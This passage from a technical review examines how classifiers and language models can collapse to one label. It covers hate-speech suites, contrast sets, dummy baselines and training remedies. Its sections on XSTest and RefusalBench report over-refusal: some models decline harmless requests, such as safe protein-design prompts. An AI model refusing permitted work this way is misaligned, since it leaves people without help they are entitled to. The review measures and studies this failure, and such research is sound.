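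Llama-3 correctly labelled more than 90% of the neutral statements about protected groups, so it does not give every input the same label. However, it labelled nearly all quoted hate speech as hateful. Averaging over the whole suite makes this failure harder to see, yet a moderator who used the model would delete most posts that quote hate speech in order to object to it.

### Equal accuracy across groups

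SiftNinja, which the researchers tested in January 2021, is the closest of the four models to a one-label classifier. It labelled 91% of the hateful cases non-hateful. It missed every case in four of the tests of hateful content, including comparisons of people to zoo animals.

SiftNinja flagged half of the hateful cases with slurs, but it also flagged two thirds of the cases where the same word has a harmless meaning, as in "this queer feeling", and more than four fifths of the non-hateful cases with reclaimed slurs. Over the whole suite, it flagged 13.4% of the non-hateful cases and only 9.0% of the hateful ones, so its balanced accuracy is below 50%. The service appears to have combined a default answer of "not hateful" with a keyword shortcut. These results are for the product in early 2021, and Two Hat may have changed it since.

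Röttger and colleagues also checked whether the models were equally accurate across groups. Many of HateCheck's templates have a slot for a group's name, so there are 421 cases each for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The seven sets are identical except for the name.

| Classifier | Lowest accuracy for any group | Highest accuracy for any group | Gap |
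|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 79.6% | 80.8% | 1.2 points |
| SiftNinja | 23.0% | 27.6% | 4.6 points |
| BERT, larger collection | 37.1% (disabled people) | 74.3% (gay people) | 37.2 points |
| BERT, smaller collection | 34.9% (women) | 73.9% (gay people) | 39.0 points |

SiftNinja looked far fairer than either BERT model when measured by the gap, because it missed nearly all the hate, whichever group was the target. A classifier that always predicts "non-hateful" would have no gap, because the templates contain the same mix of labels for every group.

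Fairness tests based on invariance show this weakness most clearly. For example, a test may replace "women" with "Muslims" in a sentence and require the same prediction. A failure is good evidence of unequal treatment, but a classifier that protects no group can still pass because it treats both sentences alike. A developer could close the gap in the BERT models by making them worse for every group, and their invariance test results would improve.

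Reporting each group's accuracy next to the gap helps, as it does for SiftNinja and Perspective, but a single accuracy figure per group can still hide unequal treatment. Suppose each group has 75 hateful and 25 harmless cases. If a model misses 20 hateful messages about women and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones about Muslims, with no other errors, its accuracy is 80% for both groups, even though it lets through abuse of women and removes harmless posts about Muslims. A fairness test therefore needs both hateful and harmless cases for each group, with a separate score for each label.

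### Contrast sets

Balanced accuracy gives half marks to a classifier that always predicts the same one of two labels. A stricter method pairs cases with different labels and awards a point only if the model gets both right. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues applied this method to ten existing datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). Experts made small changes to examples from each test set, usually altering the correct label. For example, in a review of a disappointing film, "gags are copious" became "gags are hilarious", and a failed connection with the audience became a deep one.

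An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which the model gets every member right, including the original. A classifier that always predicts the same label scores zero if every set contains at least two different labels. With two labels and sets of two, random guessing gets both members right 25% of the time.

The experts edited 488 reviews from IMDb, a sentiment dataset. A fine-tuned BERT model had 93.8% accuracy on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it classified both the original and the edited review correctly in 77.8% of pairs. People who had not written the edited reviews scored 93.9% on them and 94.3% on the originals, so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

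The three figures for BERT also suggest how it failed. It got 15.8% of the edited reviews wrong but made at least one error in 22.2% of the pairs, so in 6.4% of the pairs only the original was wrong. Its general accuracy would predict about that many errors on originals in total, so in nearly all the failed pairs BERT probably got one version right and the other wrong. If the correct labels differ, this means that it gave both versions the same label, as a one-label classifier would, although it was accurate on reviews in general.

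Parsing gives a more extreme example. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" modifies "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues took a parser that had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark and tested it on 150 such pairs. It got both sentences right in only 17.3% of the pairs. They conclude that the parser could almost never switch between the two plausible answers when the final phrase changed. They doubt that an ordinary test set would have revealed this, because such sets rarely contain sentences this closely matched.

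The same scoring would suit HateCheck, because each of its non-hateful cases is a direct contrast to a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" is to "I hate immigrants". HateCheck reports accuracy for each test rather than for each pair, but if the cases match one to one, the share of pairs a model gets right can't exceed the lower of the two accuracies. Perspective was right on only 3.8% of negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", so it would have got at most 3.8% of those pairs right.

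Contrast sets take longer to make than invariance tests. Writing and labelling an edited example took one to three minutes for most datasets, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per thousand, whereas a script can add typing errors to a million tweets overnight. The work is also hard to automate, because a program that reliably changes the correct label would usually need to be able to do the task already.

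Scores for datasets with different set sizes aren't comparable, since a model is more likely to make at least one mistake in a set of five than in a pair. Scoring whole sets also doesn't guard against a one-label classifier when the edits leave the correct answer unchanged, because the classifier can then get every example in the set right.

### Language models that must refuse some requests

A chatbot that should decline dangerous requests has to classify each request as "answer" or "refuse". Many safety tests contain only requests that it should refuse, so a model can pass them by refusing everything. *UniSAFE (2026)*, a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports a "non-harmful rate" that counts refusals and safe outputs together. GPT-5 scored higher than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of its non-harmful results were refusals. Because the rate alone can't distinguish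 a careful model from an unhelpful one, *UniSAFE* also breaks it down.

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts that differ from them by small edits, such as one about killing a person. A model that refuses everything passes all the unsafe prompts but fails all the safe ones. They added the unsafe prompts to catch models that answer everything, which would pass a test made up only of safe prompts.

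The results for three 2023 models cover most of the range. The table leaves out partial refusals, in which a model declines but then helps, or starts to help and then declines.

| Model | Safe prompts answered in full | Unsafe prompts refused in full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with its original safety instructions | 40.4% | 99.5% |
| Mistral 7B, without safety instructions | 98.4% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4 | 91.6% | 97.5% |

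On the unsafe prompts alone, Llama 2 did best of the three, but its behaviour on the safe ones suggests that it relied on individual words as a shortcut. For example, it would not explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, although it mostly recognised that the question was about a game. The researchers suspect that words like "killing" appeared mainly in unsafe requests during its safety training. They couldn't check, because Meta has not published the details of that data.

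*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 language models on 47 groups of three prompts about protein design. Within each group, the task stays the same while the target changes from a harmless human protein to one from a dangerous organism or a toxin. The researchers, who work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company interested in using language models for biological research, ran each prompt five times on each model in May 2026. They also wrote 15 plainly harmful requests that every model should refuse.

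They score each model by Youden's J, the refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. A classifier that gives every input the same label scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. With two labels, J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The table gives their results for seven of the models.

| Model | Refused, harmless target | Refused, dangerous target | Youden's J | Refused, plainly harmful request |
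|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 1.3% |

Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything and DeepSeek V3.2 almost nothing, so both were close to one-label classifiers on this material. The 15 harmful requests are enough to show this for DeepSeek V3.2. Kimi K2.6 ties for first place on those requests, and only the harmless prompts show that it wasn't distinguishing between requests. Claude's newer version refused more than twice as much harmless work as its predecessor, which a test of harmful requests alone could not detect because both versions refused 100% of them.

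The values of J assume that a model should refuse the prompts about dangerous targets. But these prompts describe legitimate research, for instance on a protein that binds to a toxin, and some biologists would say that a good assistant should help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused few of these prompts but almost all of the plainly harmful requests. If the harmful requests replace the dangerous targets in the calculation, its J rises from 0.132 to 0.922, while that of Kimi K2.6 only reaches 0.085. Kimi K2.6 therefore barely discriminated with either set of prompts, but the ranking of the other models depends on which set is used.

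The figures also describe the online services that people use, which may include filters outside the model. All of the Claude models' refusals of plainly harmful requests came from such a filter. A constant answer can therefore come from a component that the model's developers never trained on the task, and a test of outputs alone can't identify that component.

Grading adds some uncertainty, because a refusal can take many forms. Röttger and colleagues had people read every XSTest answer and compared their judgements with a simple search for phrases like "I'm sorry". The search counted GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply began with condolences. It found refusals in only 7.5% of Mistral 7B's answers to unsafe prompts, while the human readers found full refusals in 23.5% and partial ones in another 12.5%. Both methods ranked the models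 in the same order, but errors of this size could easily hide a moderate bias towards one label.

### What a good score leaves open

Failing an MFT proves that a model has a weakness, but passing one shows only that it doesn't have that weakness. Gardner and colleagues call this "negative predictive power", and HateCheck and XSTest acknowledge the same limit for their suites. A classifier that passes balanced MFTs about negation can't be giving all those sentences the same label, but it could still do that with sarcasm, or with 300-word messages, which are much longer than HateCheck's cases (about nine words on average).

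The choice of cases limits this evidence further. An MFT needs a correct label that people agree on, so testers leave out controversial cases. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues reduced 59 candidate functionalities to 29, partly for this reason. They excluded humour because whether a joke is hateful depends on the reader's values. Five annotators then labelled each case, and the researchers removed 173 of the original 3,901, mostly because they shared a template with a disputed case. The remaining cases have very reliable labels, but they are clearer than much of what a moderator sees. Invariance tests can cover disputed jokes because nobody has to decide whether the original is hateful, but a classifier that gives every text the same label would again pass on those jokes.

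Balanced labels also do not stop a model from using wording that reveals the answer. Contrast pairs make such shortcuts harder to find because the two versions share most of their words. But if the editor always changes "hate" to "love", a model can solve the pairs using those two words alone.

The danger is greatest when developers train on the tests. Gardner and colleagues kept their contrast sets out of the training data because a model could otherwise learn new simple rules from the way the experts edit. A developer who trains on labelled pairs therefore needs others for testing, preferably by different writers and from different templates. Some of the test examples should be real messages of the kind the classifier will receive, with both labels represented.

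## Other checks that reveal a one-label classifier

Some checks need neither new test cases nor further training. The easiest is to run the test suite on dummy classifiers, which ignore the text and always return the same label. A developer can write one for each label in a few lines of code. If a dummy passes a test, a real model that always predicts that label would pass it too.

Three dummy classifiers, each of which gives the same output for every input, pass every invariance test (INV) and every directional test (DIR) in the CheckList sentiment suite. One always answers "negative" and one always answers "positive". The third gives both labels a probability of 0.5, which Luz de Araujo and Roth count as "neutral". It passes the minimum functionality tests (MFTs) labelled "neutral" and those labelled "not negative", which accept a neutral or a positive answer. About 43% of the MFTs are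 labelled "negative", so no dummy can pass more than about 57% of them.

These results give the developer a floor for judging a real model. If the best dummy has a pass rate of *d* and the model has a pass rate of *s*, then

(*s* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

is 0 for a model no better than the dummy and 1 for a perfect one. On HateCheck, always answering "hateful" is right in 68.8% of cases. Perspective's 76.6% therefore becomes 0.25, and the 63.2% of the BERT model trained on the smaller tweet collection becomes −0.18.

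The formula doesn't work for invariance tests, because *d* is 1 and the denominator is zero. No model can do better than a dummy on these tests. Failures are still worth counting as faults, but a high pass rate is reassuring only if another check has shown that the model uses the text.

More elaborate dummies can imitate narrower shortcuts. For example, a dummy scores 100% on HateCheck if it looks up each case's functionality and returns the only correct label for that functionality.

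Running dummy classifiers through a test suite shows a developer which results to distrust, but it can't show whether a particular model has collapsed to one label.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers use a broader version of this idea called mutation testing. They introduce small faults into a working program and run the test suite on each faulty version, or mutant. If a mutant passes every test, the suite probably has a gap. The share of mutants that fail at least one test is the suite's mutation score.

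A developer could make mutants of a classifier by swapping two labels or by deleting every negation before the text reaches the model. They could also add a constant to the raw score for one label, and increase it to produce a series of mutants between the working model and a one-label classifier. Suppose a model is 97% confident that a review is positive. Adding 2 to the raw score for "negative" lowers that confidence to about 81%, and adding 7 makes the model 97% confident that the review is negative. With a large enough constant, every text gets the label "negative".

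As the constant grows, the MFT pass rate falls to that of the "negative" dummy, while the INV pass rate ends at 100%. A developer who chose between these mutants by their INV results alone would therefore pick one of the most damaged.

Mutation testing is harder to apply to classifiers because even a good one fails some tests. A single failure can't count as rejecting a mutant, so the developer needs another criterion, such as a pass rate significantly below the original model's. Some mutants should also survive, since deleting "the" from every text may do no harm, and adding a small constant may even correct a bias the model already had.

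### Comparing label shares in each domain

A developer can check the model itself by comparing how often it predicts each label with how often that label is the right answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth used this comparison to find that their sentiment model labelled 95% of film reviews negative. They compared the frequencies separately for the reviews and for the suite's template sentences. Combining the two sets could have hidden the problem.

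Suppose that a model labels most film reviews negative and most tweets positive, although half of each are truly negative:

| Texts | Number | Truly negative | Predicted negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| Tweets | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Both together | 200 | 100 | 100 |

In the bottom row, the model predicts exactly the right number of negative texts, which is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%. The separate rows show that it can't be right on more than 55% of either kind of text. It must have labelled at least 45 positive reviews as negative and at least 45 negative tweets as positive, but these errors cancel out in the total.

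The published figures could cancel out in the same way. In a mixture of about 47% film reviews and 53% MFT sentences, Luz de Araujo and Roth's collapsed model would label 45.2% of the texts negative, which is also the true share. Other mixtures would give different totals, but they still wouldn't show that the model predicted negative too often on one kind of text and too rarely on the other.

Counting a model's predictions requires no labels, so a developer can also do it for the unlabelled tweets in a suite. A lopsided count does not prove collapse, because most tweets to airlines may be complaints. Labelling a random sample of 100 tweets gives an estimate of the true share of complaints to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 60% from 99%.

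The choice of groups matters because a model might treat texts differently according to their length, source or template. But small groups can look skewed by chance. A model that is equally likely to predict either label will often give 13 or 14 out of 20 texts the same label.

Reading comprehension has no fixed labels, but a developer can record where in the passage each answer begins and count how often the model returns an empty answer. Luz de Araujo and Roth discovered their models' fixed answers by reading the outputs. Counting the answers that consist of the first word or a full stop would have revealed the same pattern and shown how common it was.

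A classifier can predict each label in the right proportion and still be wrong about every text, for example if half the texts are negative and it always swaps the two labels. Detecting such failures requires comparing individual predictions with the correct labels.

### Accuracy on ordinary data

Developers already have ordinary labelled data held out of training, so measuring accuracy on it again after training on the suite takes very little effort. In Luz de Araujo and Roth's reading comprehension experiment, this check exposed the collapse immediately, even though the models did very well on the suite.

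The failure is less obvious in tasks with two labels, where a dummy can get a respectable score. The next table gives examples, using the label shares of the datasets in the earlier experiments. F1 for a label is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct and the share of texts with that label that the model finds.

| Data | Dummy | Accuracy | Another common measure |
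|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Always "positive" | 52.8% | |
| Quora question pairs | Always "not duplicate" | 63.3% | F1 for "duplicate": 0 |
| Quora question pairs | Always "duplicate" | 36.8% | F1 for "duplicate": 53.7% |
| Tweets, 5% hateful | Always "non-hateful" | 95.0% | Macro F1: 48.7% |

Accuracy is useless as a check on the tweets, because a classifier that finds no hate scores 95%. F1 for "duplicate" exposes one of the question-pair dummies but gives the other a higher score than accuracy does. A developer should therefore compute the dummies' scores with the project's measure and also look at the accuracy for each label.

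A smaller drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. After plain training on the full sentiment suite, Luz de Araujo and Roth's model misclassified 77 of the 436 test reviews, up from 36 before. If most of the new errors were positive reviews labelled negative, the model had begun to favour one label. If the new errors were split evenly between positive and negative reviews, that would suggest a different problem. The article gives only the overall accuracy for this model, which doesn't show which of these happened.

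Ordinary data also can't reveal a collapse on other kinds of text, such as the airline tweets in the sentiment suite. If the classifier will be used on tweets, the developer needs labelled tweets too.

### How often researchers check for side effects

A one-label classifier produced by suite training is an extreme case of specification overfitting, as described in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024). A specification metric measures a property that developers want in addition to success on the main task, such as fairness or robustness to typing errors. Specification overfitting occurs when training improves one of these metrics but worsens performance on the main task or on another specification metric. The paper's example is a system that always predicts the same outcome, which is robust to attacks but poor at its task.

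One survey covered papers from major AI conferences and journals published between 2018 and mid-2023. From 442 relevant papers, it selected the most cited in each field and year, and analysed 74 of them in detail. Of these 74, 62 tried to improve a specification metric, and 48 included some analysis that could detect specification overfitting.

The figures for the 62 are more informative, because the 48 include papers that only measured a specification. Sixteen of the 62 had no such analysis, and six did not report performance on the main task at all. Roth and colleagues set a fairly high standard, requiring a paper to report at least two specification metrics or examine task performance in more detail, for instance by subgroup. Only two of the 74 did both. A single accuracy figure for the main task did not count as an analysis, because an average can stay the same while rare cases get much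 worse.

The sample favours influential papers and ends in 2023, so it may not represent current practice. It covers image recognition and tabular data as well as text. Still, these were among the most cited papers in their fields, and about a quarter of those that tried to improve a metric did not check closely enough for harm elsewhere.

Developers may soon have a stronger incentive to pursue such metrics. Roth and colleagues argue that the European Union's AI Act, which uses technical standards to determine compliance, implicitly assumes that adapting a system to meet a specification won't harm its overall performance. A one-label classifier is a counterexample if the specification requires only stable predictions. But the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate as well as robust, which should rule out the most obvious cases if the standards measure accuracy on suitable text.

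### Holding out part of the suite

Accuracy on ordinary data can't show whether a model has learned a general skill from the suite or only the patterns of its tests. To investigate this, Luz de Araujo and Roth divide the suite's functionalities into groups. For each group, they train a new model on all the other groups and measure its pass rate on each functionality in the group left out. The suite score is the average of these pass rates over all functionalities.

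The held-out groups can be single functionalities, whole functionality classes or test types. Holding out one functionality at a time catches a model that learns a separate rule for each template. Holding out a class is stricter, because the model can't reuse a shortcut learned from closely related functionalities. Holding out a test type shows whether training on, for example, labelled tests also improves results on invariance tests.

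The two researchers then combine the suite score, *s*_T, with performance on ordinary data, *s*_iid, by taking the harmonic mean:

*G* = 2 · *s*_T · *s*_iid / (*s*_T + *s*_iid)

The harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two scores when they are far apart. A reading comprehension model with a 90% pass rate and 3.82% exact match has an arithmetic mean of 47% but a harmonic mean of only 7.3%. The effect is much weaker with two labels, where a one-label classifier that passes 83% of a suite and is right on half the ordinary data still gets 62.4%.

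Rearranging the formula also gives the average pass rates from the published sentiment scores. The first four rows of the table are for plain training on ordinary data and then on the suite, and assume an ordinary accuracy of 82.34%. The last row uses the original model's accuracy of 91.74%.

| Tests held out of training | Combined score | Implied pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.31 | 100% |
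| One functionality at a time | 86.58 | 91% |
| One functionality class at a time | 80.95 | 80% |
| One test type at a time | 65.98 | 55% |
| No suite training | 72.94 | 61% |

The model trained on every functionality passed nearly all new cases of the same kinds. Models trained with whole classes held out failed about one case in five, still much better than without suite training. Models trained with test types held out did worse than the original model on both the suite and film reviews.

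### Which accuracy enters the score

These calculations depend on which model's accuracy enters the formula. Each held-out group requires a separately trained model, and these models' accuracy on ordinary data may differ greatly. However, Luz de Araujo and Roth list only one accuracy on ordinary data for each combination of training procedure and method. For sentiment, it is 82.34%, the accuracy of the model trained on the whole suite. They don't say explicitly whether the held-out scores use this figure.

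Their reading comprehension results suggest that they do. With five methods, the models trained on the whole suite had exact match scores between 0.61% and 3.82%. If so, the harmonic mean could be at most 1.21 to 7.36, depending on the method, even with a perfect pass rate. All 15 held-out scores for these methods are below the relevant limit, by no more than about 10%. If the formula had used each held-out model's own exact match, dozens of models trained on different parts of the suite would have had to collapse to almost the same level. This seems very unlikely, though only the researchers' code could confirm it.

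If the sentiment scores follow the same rule, the held-out-type score of 65.98 omits the clearest sign of collapse, which is low accuracy on the film reviews. The model trained without MFTs classified at most 52.1% of them correctly, but the formula uses 82.34%. The model's poor MFT results do lower the suite score. Using its own review accuracy, between 42.4% and 52.1%, would put the combined score between 48 and 54. The researchers found the collapse by inspecting the model's predictions.

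The average over test types can also hide a model that gives every tweet the same label. A model trained without INVs might do this and still pass all the held-out INVs. It would also pass the sentiment DIRs if its probabilities don't vary. Only the held-out MFTs can expose such a model, so a developer should report the three results separately.

Luz de Araujo and Roth probably name the wrong training procedure when they report that one sentiment model beat the baseline on held-out test types. They attribute the result to dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, combined with training on ordinary data and then on the suite. But the table in the preprint gives this combination a score of 68.13, below the baseline of 72.94. The only score above the baseline is 74.03, for dropout with a mixture of ordinary and suite data from the start. The journal version,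 *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, repeats the claim. If the text is wrong, no model trained on the suite alone in the second stage beat the baseline on held-out test types for sentiment.

Holding out tests can take a lot of compute. The question-pair suite has about 50 functionalities, so leaving out one at a time requires about 50 training runs for each method, compared with three for leaving out one test type at a time. The results also describe the training procedure, not the released model, which will usually have trained on the whole suite. That model could collapse to one label on some kind of text even if the models trained with tests held out did not, so it still needs the checks that take less compute.

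The held-out tests also come from the same suite as the training tests, so they may share templates, vocabulary and gaps in coverage. Luz de Araujo and Roth treat them only as a stand-in for behaviour that the suite doesn't cover.

### Writing new tests after each repair

The most laborious check is to write new labelled tests every time someone repairs the model. New tests can reveal damage the repair may have caused, whereas held-out tests measure how the model performs on gaps the developer created on purpose.

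HateCheck suggests repairing a model by adding training examples that resemble the tests it failed. Roth and colleagues point out that the paper also warns that these examples might introduce other biases. The harmless scholarship tweet with spaced-out letters shows the kind of error to look for. After a developer trains a model on disguised hate speech, the new tests should include harmless messages with the same disguises.

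The tests that a classifier fails often share a label. If they were all harmless posts that it had flagged as hateful, a repaired model that calls everything non-hateful will pass them all. In addition to the failed tests, the developer must rerun the hateful cases that the model used to get right and write new cases with both labels.

Ribeiro and Lundberg built this cycle into AdaTest (2022), a method in which a language model proposes tests and people decide which ones are valid and reveal real faults. After each repair, the search starts again on the repaired model. Automatic suggestions reduce the work of writing new tests, but a person still has to decide what the correct answers are.

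The number of new tests limits what a developer can conclude from them. If a model passes all 30 of 30 independent new cases, its true failure rate on cases of that kind could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 passes with no failures. If the 30 cases share a template, they are not independent, and the conclusion is much weaker.

Once a developer trains on a set of new tests, the next round needs another set.

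## Changes to training that prevent collapse

Developers can change the training so that a constant answer no longer gives a low loss, or so that the model is less likely to learn to give one. For text classifiers, the best-tested change is to mix ordinary labelled examples with the test suite during training. Three other remedies, mainly from research on images and language models, are holding the target prediction fixed, rewarding variety across a batch, and freezing part of the model.

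### Mixing in labelled examples

When two labels are equally common, a classifier that gives the same output for every input does best on labelled examples by assigning each label a probability of 0.5, but on invariance pairs by being fully confident in one label. It therefore can't do well on both. If half the training examples are labelled and the other half are invariance pairs, its average loss is at least 0.693, whereas a classifier that is always right, confident and consistent can have a loss close to zero.

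This protection weakens when labelled examples are rare. A constant classifier can lower its average loss to about 0.28 when one example in ten is labelled, and to about 0.08 when one in fifty is.

Luz de Araujo and Roth tried two ways of mixing ordinary data with the suite. They fine-tuned BERT either on the mixture in a single stage, or on ordinary data alone and then on the mixture. The table shows the scores on ordinary data in per cent, averaged over the eight training methods except in the first row, which is for plain training only.

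| Procedure | Sentiment | Question pairs | Reading comprehension | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.74 | 91.28 | 84.58 | 89.20 |
| Ordinary data, then suite alone | 82.34 | 87.82 | 32.39 | 67.52 |
| Single mixed stage | 84.12 | 80.47 | 64.41 | 76.33 |
| Ordinary data, then mixture | 90.31 | 90.78 | 82.85 | 87.98 |

Compared with training on ordinary data only, the last procedure changed the scores by −1.43, −0.50 and −1.73 points on the three tasks.

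The overall averages depend heavily on the failures in reading comprehension. Without that task, training on the suite alone in the second stage averages 85.1, better than the 82.3 of the single mixed stage. But the single mixed stage did badly with only some of the methods, so its average is misleading too.

Two of the seven additions to plain training, a stronger penalty on large weights (L2) and more dropout, are standard ways to limit overfitting. Linear probing freezes the encoder (everything except the last layer) and trains only the last layer. A variant then fine-tunes the whole network.

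The other three methods divide the training data into groups, one for each functionality, and treat any ordinary data in the mixture as one more group. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features that have the same relation to the label in every group. Group DRO minimises the highest group loss. Fish maximises the inner product of the groups' gradients, which favours updates that help several groups at once.

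These are the exact match scores on SQuAD for each method:

| Method | Ordinary data, then suite alone | Single mixed stage | Ordinary data, then mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.82 | 85.45 | 83.41 |
| L2 | 0.83 | 86.02 | 83.71 |
| More dropout | 1.57 | 85.13 | 84.92 |
| Linear probing | 84.05 | 16.58 | 83.97 |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 1.15 | 86.13 | 83.69 |
| IRM | 83.05 | 10.94 | 82.21 |
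| Group DRO | 0.61 | 74.51 | 78.43 |
| Fish | 84.03 | 70.50 | 82.46 |

In the single mixed stage, the three group methods lost accuracy on all three tasks. IRM did worst, with 50.6% on question pairs, where always answering "not duplicate" gives 63.3%. Luz de Araujo and Roth suspect that the models trained on too little ordinary data, because it was only one group among as many as 54. Linear probing failed because its encoder had never trained on the task, and BERT's general features were not good enough on their own. The other four methods averaged 89.3 over the three tasks in this stage, about the same as training on ordinary data only.

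Training on ordinary data first and then on the mixture prevented collapse with every method. The worst of the 24 models (eight methods on three tasks) lost 6.2 points. The models also learned the suite. With plain training, the combined scores imply a pass rate of about 97% on new cases of the same kinds in all three tasks.

Models trained with IRM or Fish did not collapse in reading comprehension, even when the second stage of training used only the suite. Their combined scores imply that they passed about 98% of new suite cases while keeping an exact-match score above 83%. This may be because both methods discourage rules that work for only some functionalities, such as giving a fixed answer for every Wikipedia passage. But IRM is not a general safeguard, since on film reviews it was less accurate than plain training (79.4% against 82.3%).

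Mixing works well in reading comprehension because the labelled questions and the invariance tests both use Wikipedia text, so a fixed answer that satisfies the invariance loss is wrong on very similar labelled examples. In sentiment analysis, the airline tweets are unlabelled, so mixing doesn't stop a model from giving all of them the same label.

The most direct test of mixing would be to train on ordinary data and the suite without its minimum functionality tests (MFTs), then count the predicted labels. Luz de Araujo and Roth report such counts only for models that trained on suite data alone in the second stage, but they also report combined scores for held-out test types. For sentiment with plain training, these scores imply an average pass rate of about 60% after the two-stage mixture, 55% after training on the suite alone, and 61% without any suite training, assuming the scores were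 calculated using the accuracy of the model trained on the whole suite. Mixing therefore seems to undo most of the damage, but training on two test types didn't help the models with the third.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also found only limited benefits for other kinds of unseen tests. In reading comprehension, none of the 24 combinations of procedure and method significantly improved the combined score when they held out whole functionality classes. This helps explain why they still advised against training on behavioural tests, even though mixing had largely prevented catastrophic accuracy loss. They hoped better algorithms would eventually make such training worthwhile.

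### When the agreement loss comes too early

Researchers had faced a similar problem years earlier in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) trained image classifiers with the Π-model, which processes each image twice with different random distortions and dropout. The loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a weight times the mean squared difference between the two predictions.

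They started this weight at zero and raised it over the first 80 passes through the data. If they raised it too quickly, the network easily got stuck in a degenerate solution that did not classify the images meaningfully. They give no figures for these failures. With the slow increase and 4,000 labels, the Π-model had an error rate of 12.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Training on the labelled images alone gave 34.9%.

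Labelled examples in the mixture don't always prevent a degenerate solution, at least if the agreement loss dominates before the network has learned anything. This is less of a concern for BERT, which starts with a good deal of knowledge about language. In the single mixed stage, plain training reached 91.3% on film reviews without gradually increasing the weight of the agreement loss.

### Holding the target prediction fixed

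An invariance loss can fall because the target changes, as well as because the prediction that should match it changes. Chen and He studied this in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020) using a Siamese network, which processes two versions of an input with the same weights. They trained the network without labels to give similar output vectors for two distorted versions of an image. They then measured how much it had learned by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its features, using the 1,000 labelled categories of ImageNet.

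SimSiam trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. It uses a stop-gradient, which treats one of the two outputs as a constant during each update. With the stop-gradient, a classifier built on the network was 67.7% accurate. Without it, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, the network gave the same vector for every image, and accuracy was 0.1%, the same as guessing.

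However, the stop-gradient alone did not prevent collapse. SimSiam also has a predictor, a small network that transforms one output before the comparison. When Chen and He removed it, accuracy was again 0.1%. SimSiam's loss is symmetric, so each output is the target in one half of the loss and the prediction in the other. Without the predictor, the stop-gradient only halves the size of the gradient and doesn't change its direction. A version in which only one output is the target also failed without the predictor.

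That one-sided version resembles Luz de Araujo and Roth's invariance loss with the prediction for the original text, ŷ₀, as a fixed target. Fixing ŷ₀ within each step may therefore not be enough, because the next step computes a new target with the updated weights. The comparison is limited, though, because SimSiam starts from random weights and outputs vectors with no fixed meaning, whereas a sentiment classifier has already learned its task. Chen and He suggest that SimSiam avoids collapse by alternating between two optimisation problems, but *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) argues instead that its gradient pushes the outputs away from their common centre.

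A stronger remedy is to compute the targets once and keep them fixed throughout training. Shafayat and colleagues tried this after 1,200 steps of training for agreement had left their language model answering "1" to every mathematics problem. They had the original model answer every problem, stored its most common answer to each, and rewarded the model in training for matching these answers. Training was much more stable, and performance was comparable to that with moving targets.

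With stored targets, a model that always answers "1" collects a reward only on problems where the original model's most common answer was 1.

A developer could do the same with a text classifier by storing its predictions for the original tweets and training it to give the edited versions the same labels. If 60% of the stored labels are negative, a constant classifier has an average loss of at least 0.673. But this training also teaches the classifier to repeat its mistakes on the edited tweets, and it doesn't help if the original classifier already gives nearly every tweet the same label.

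Some methods let the target change slowly. In temporal ensembling, Laine and Aila average the network's predictions for each image over earlier passes through the data, giving recent passes more weight. On photographs of house numbers with 500 labels, the error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.7% for the Π-model. Mean Teacher averages the network's weights instead of its predictions. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) describes both as ways to get a more stable target. Neither rules out a constant solution, because the average of many constant predictions is also constant.

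Shafayat and colleagues also found two remedies that keep the moving targets. The first is to stop training early, at a point chosen with a validation set. They set aside 1% of the problems, with correct answers, and used them to find a stopping point close to the peak on their other test sets. The second is to train on easier problems. When trained on the easiest third, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. They could also select these problems without labels, by how often the model gave its most common answer. Neither remedy makes the constant answer less rewarding, and the researchers note that a longer run on the easy problems could still collapse.

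### How one answer spreads to every question

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves, for a simplified training process, that majority rewards make a model's answers to a single question converge on the one that was most common at the start. If that answer was wrong, training reinforces the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) has a similar proof.

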